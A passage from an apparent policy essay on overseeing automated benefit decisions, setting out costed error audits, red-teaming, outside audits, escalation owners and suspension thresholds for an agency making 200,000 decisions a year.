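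A benefits agency could do the same with error rates. Say random audits find that five regional offices get 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 4.0 per cent of decisions wrong. The agency compares the last office with the average of the other four, about 1.9 per cent, and its manager has to explain the gap of 2.1 points. The agency should repeat the audit with a new sample before blaming anyone. If it checks 300 files per office, an office with a true error rate of 2 per cent will show a rate of 4 per cent or more by chance about one time in 50, and at least one of five such offices will do so about 9 per cent of the time.

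Comparing offices fails if they all run the same faulty software. All five offices might get 4 per cent wrong, and each would look normal next to the others, so the agency would need at least one office to use a different product or the old process. It can also compare products before it buys. Officials on the Pentagon's Maven programme gave several vendors small contracts and tested their work before committing to larger ones, according to GAO. GSA runs leading language models through the same set of tests to judge whether new versions are worth their higher prices.

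People also game yardsticks. Shleifer's own example was Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which had begun paying hospitals a fixed price for each type of case. Some hospitals then recorded more serious diagnoses, which paid better. A benefits office could pass difficult claims to another region or adopt a generous definition of a correct answer, and a vendor could train its product on the test questions. To prevent the last of these, M-25-22 tells agencies to use test data that the vendor cannot see. For offices, the best protection is to have outsiders draw the sample and decide which answers are right.

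### A programme for 200,000 decisions a year

Suppose an agency makes 200,000 automated decisions a year and gets 2 per cent of them, or 4,000, wrong, about the same share as its staff used to. Each month, reviewers re-decide 300 random cases without seeing the system's answers. They should find about six errors a month, though the number will vary by chance. At three hours a case and $60 an hour, the checks cost $648,000 a year. This cost and those below are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

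| Check | Cost per year | Time to a result | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random check of 300 a month | $648,000 | About a month | Common errors, including those nobody notices | Very rare failures, and unlawful rules that reviewers also follow |
| Sorting appeals and complaints | $50,000 | Three months to a year | Errors that people recognise, and unlawful rules | Overpayments, and people who don't object |
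| Yearly red team | $150,000 | Up to a year, plus a few weeks | Rare failures that someone can provoke | How often they happen in ordinary work |
| Outside audit every three years | $150,000 | About 18 months once it starts | Unlawful aims, missing records and misleading measures | Whatever has changed since the auditors looked |

GAO took 18 months to complete its study of AI purchases. In that time this agency would make another 6,000 wrong decisions, so it can't rely on outside audits to catch an ordinary fault. Appeals take little work to sort but reveal few of the errors. If people objected at the rates in the earlier example of a benefits office, 48 of the 4,000 errors would reach a tribunal. The random checks would find about 72 in a year. But even a year of checks would probably miss a failure that affects one decision in 10,000, so the agency also needs a red team.

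Correcting only the 72 files would leave more than 3,900 people with wrong decisions, so reviewers have to record the cause of each error. If 36 of the 72 errors arose because the software misread the income of people paid weekly, that fault, scaled up, affects about 2,000 decisions a year. The agency can fix it once, then search its records for everyone paid weekly.

For each type of finding, an agency needs to name in advance someone with the power to act on it. Otherwise the agency may spend months deciding who is responsible, as airport security officials did.

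| Finding | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more errors in a month's sample | Head of operations | Suspend the system within five working days |
| Several errors with the same cause | Manager of the system | Repair the cause within 30 days, and past cases within 90 |
| Judges overturn more decisions than the agency's limit | Chief lawyer | Decide within 30 days who else the reasoning covers |
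| The red team obtains a claimant's records | Head of security | Disable the feature within a day, and retest with new cases within 30 |
| An outside auditor makes a recommendation | Head of the agency | Reply publicly within 60 days, and have the auditor retest within a year |

If the error rate stayed at 2 per cent, a limit of 12 would lead the agency to suspend the system in about 2 per cent of months, or once every four or five years. If the rate doubled to 4 per cent, each monthly sample would have a 54 per cent chance of reaching the limit, and there would be a 90 per cent chance that at least one of three samples reached it.

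The agency should require stronger evidence than one good month before restarting the system, because a system with a 4 per cent error rate would stay under the limit in 46 per cent of months. It could run the repaired version as a shadow test on 600 new cases and allow no more than 15 errors. A version with a 2 per cent error rate would have about an 85 per cent chance of passing, and one with a 4 per cent error rate about a 3 per cent chance. Staff would use the old process in the meantime. If that process is so slow that claimants would go without money, the agency should pay them provisionally.

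The reviewers should not report to the system's manager, who has an interest in a lower error count. If the person responsible for correcting a finding misses the deadline, the finding should go automatically to the inspector general and the legislature, and the agency should stop spending on new features until that person has dealt with it.

The whole programme costs about $1 million a year, or $5 a decision. If a wrong decision costs a claimant or the taxpayer $1,000 on average, the agency's 4,000 wrong decisions a year cost $4 million, and the programme pays for itself if it prevents a quarter of them. Repairing the weekly-pay fault alone would prevent half. If the agency only files the reports, it spends the $1 million and prevents none.
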